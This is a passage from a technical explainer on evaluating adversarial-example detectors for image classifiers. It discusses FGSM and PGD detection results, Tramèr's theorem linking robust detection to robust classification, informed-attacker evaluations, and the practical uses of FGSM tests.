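For other detectors, too, neither FGSM nor PGD is always easier to detect. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares several detectors, including one that Hu and colleagues published in 2019. On CIFAR-10, the Hu detector's AUC was 0.845 for FGSM and 0.586 for PGD, but on ImageNet it was 0.726 for FGSM and 0.860 for PGD. The FGSM step was 0.05 and the PGD limit was 0.02, so these figures reflect both the type of attack and its size. They still show that which attack is easier to detect can depend on the dataset and classifier, because the detector and the attack sizes were the same in both cases.

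A detector's AUC on another attack can be higher or lower than its AUC on FGSM images. To find out how a detector handles PGD or CW, an evaluator has to test it on them. Even joint scoring, which requires a detector to catch every successful attack on an image, covers only the attacks the evaluator included.

### What robust detection would imply

A much stronger claim is that a detector catches every harmful change up to a given size. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that such a detector would also solve much of the problem of classifying adversarial images correctly.

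The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects it or gives it the correct label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x′. A classifier that never rejects can then work as follows:

1. Run the system on x′, and if it gives a label, use that label.
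2. If it rejects x′, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts.
3. Use the label of the accepted image.

The search must succeed because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system must label it correctly. A detector that is robust at 8/255 would therefore give a classifier that is robust at 4/255.

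Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. The code can therefore detect twice as many errors as it can correct, and both limits depend on the distance between valid messages.

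The new classifier would be impractical because searching every image near x′ is intractable for a deep network, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into an equally impractical detector robust at ε.

### Checking published claims against the theorem

This gives readers a way to judge a claim of robust detection, because they can compare it with the best robust classifiers at half the distance. Tramèr did so for 14 published detectors. When a paper gave an FPR and a miss rate, he estimated the implied robust accuracy as at least

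1 − FPR − miss rate − classifier's error rate on clean images.

One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had an FPR of 20% and a miss rate of 19%, and its classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% for L2 changes of up to 4.0, while the best classifier he knew of had an accuracy of 10% at the smaller distance of 2.0.

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much better than the best one available at the time. The table shows five detectors whose methods appeared earlier.

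| Detector | Images | ε | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | At least 43% | 36% |
| One detector per class (Yin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (L2) | At least 90% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | At least 81% | 59% |
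| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | At least 67% | 54% |

The theorem doesn't prove that any of these claims is false. A detector could be a breakthrough, or unlimited computation at test time could make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts the second possibility because robust classification seems to be limited by data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones.

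Results with mathematical guarantees are also consistent with the theorem. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for perturbations up to 8/255.

The theorem doesn't apply to an AUC on fixed FGSM images, because its premise covers every image within ε of the original, and FGSM produces only one of them. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only rise or fall by exactly ε, there would be 2³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10⁹²⁵. The search in the proof could end on any nearby image the detector accepts, and a test on FGSM images gives no reason to trust that image's label.

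The AUC also doesn't give the FPR and miss rate at a single threshold, which the calculation needs. Tramèr left out papers that reported only an AUC because he could derive no useful bound from it.

By this argument, an AUC of 0.99 on FGSM images is neither suspicious nor evidence of robustness. Most of the detectors in the table of implied accuracies were tested on a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. The implied breakthroughs follow only if the detectors catch all attacks of the stated size, so a claim to catch only the tested attacks does not imply a breakthrough.

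### Reporting unaware and informed attackers separately

Yun and colleagues keep the two kinds of attacker apart. Their detector needs only clean images, and it rests on the hypothesis that an attack's effect grows sharply at a few layers of the classifier. It combines two measurements:

- Small networks learn to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the last hidden layer. The score depends on the size of the reconstruction errors and on how far they concentrate in a few layers.
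- The detector slightly transforms the image and measures how much the prediction changes, relative to the change in the internal features.

It converts each of the two measurements to a normal score based on clean images, then squares the scores and adds them, so an unusually low measurement raises the final score as much as an equally unusual high one.

Yun and colleagues report that, for FGSM at ε = 0.05 and attackers unaware of the detector, the AUC averaged over five runs was 0.9985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on ImageNet. They call this setting "limited knowledge", though Carlini and Wagner use that term for an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its parameters, so comparing the two papers requires checking their definitions.

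Against informed attackers, they fix the FPR and report the share of correctly classified images on which the attack doesn't succeed, where success means both fooling the classifier and passing the detector. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the undetected rate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the results were:

| Informed attack | Classifier | Undetected rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the combined score | Ordinary | 77% to 79% |
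| Orthogonal-PGD | Ordinary | 66% |
| Directly against the combined score | Adversarially trained | 6% to 7% |

The detector with a near-perfect FGSM AUC therefore missed most attacks from attackers who took it into account, even though the allowed change was smaller than in the FGSM test. Even at an FPR of 50%, the direct attack had an undetected rate of 25% to 31%. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and list stronger informed attacks as further work, so the true undetected rates could be higher.

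The FGSM results also do not predict which detector will do better against an informed attacker. *BEYOND*, which uses a large pretrained network, had an FGSM AUC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than that of the detector by Yun and colleagues. Under Orthogonal-PGD at ε = 0.01, *BEYOND* had an undetected rate of 12%, compared with 25% for the other detector. At ε = 8/255 the order reversed, with 86% for *BEYOND* and 66% for the other detector.

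Tramèr's theorem can help judge whether the result for the adversarially trained classifier is plausible. If that classifier gets 85% of clean images right, an undetected rate of 6.7% and an FPR of 5% imply a robust accuracy of at least 0.85 × 0.933 − 0.05, or about 74%, at 4/255. Tramèr puts the best classifier's robust accuracy at about 79% at that distance, so the result would not require a breakthrough. If clean accuracy were 95%, the implied figure would be about 84%, which is above that best, and the result would deserve much more scrutiny.

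### What an FGSM test is good for

Carlini and Wagner consider FGSM a reasonable first test and object only to stopping there. FGSM is also quick and repeatable, so it is useful for some jobs that have little to do with security.

| Use | What to measure | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline check | AUC, against a known result for the same setup | The attack, detector and scoring code work together |
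| Regression test | Scores on a saved set of images | A software change hasn't altered the detector's behaviour on these images |
| Unsophisticated attacker | TPR at 1% FPR, across several values of ε | The detector catches this share of plain FGSM attacks on this classifier |
| Copied attack | TPR at 1% FPR on images from other networks | The detector catches this share of FGSM images that someone made elsewhere and reused |

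In a pipeline check with FGSM, the expected AUC depends on the detector. A supervised detector trained and tested on FGSM at 8/255 should usually score close to 1, so an AUC of 0.55 suggests a wrong pixel scale, a wrong layer or mismatched labels. The same AUC could be correct for a detector trained only on clean images, as the out-of-distribution detectors described earlier show.

A low AUC that remains after these checks is useful evidence. If a correctly built detector misses half of all successful FGSM attacks at 8/255, its designer can't claim that it catches adversarial images in general, however well it does on PGD. Carlini and Wagner found that some detectors that their designers had tested only on MNIST could not catch even FGSM on CIFAR-10.

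A regression test is a fixed test that is rerun after every change to the code. The evaluator saves the FGSM images once and compares the detector's new scores with the old ones, image by image. Comparing only AUCs would miss a fault that doubles every score and makes the old threshold useless. Generating the FGSM images again each time also helps. If the scores on the saved images match the old scores but the new images differ from the saved ones, the fault is probably in the attack code or the classifier's gradient.

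FGSM can also represent an attacker who runs a standard attack from a public library and knows nothing about the detector. This attacker can still choose ε, so the claim should rest on the detector's worst result over the range of ε. Detection tests can't show whether real attackers behave this way.

Attacks that reuse existing adversarial images need their own test set, because whoever made the images probably used a different network. The evaluator can make FGSM images on several substitute classifiers, keep those that also fool the protected classifier, and score them separately from images made with the protected classifier's gradient.
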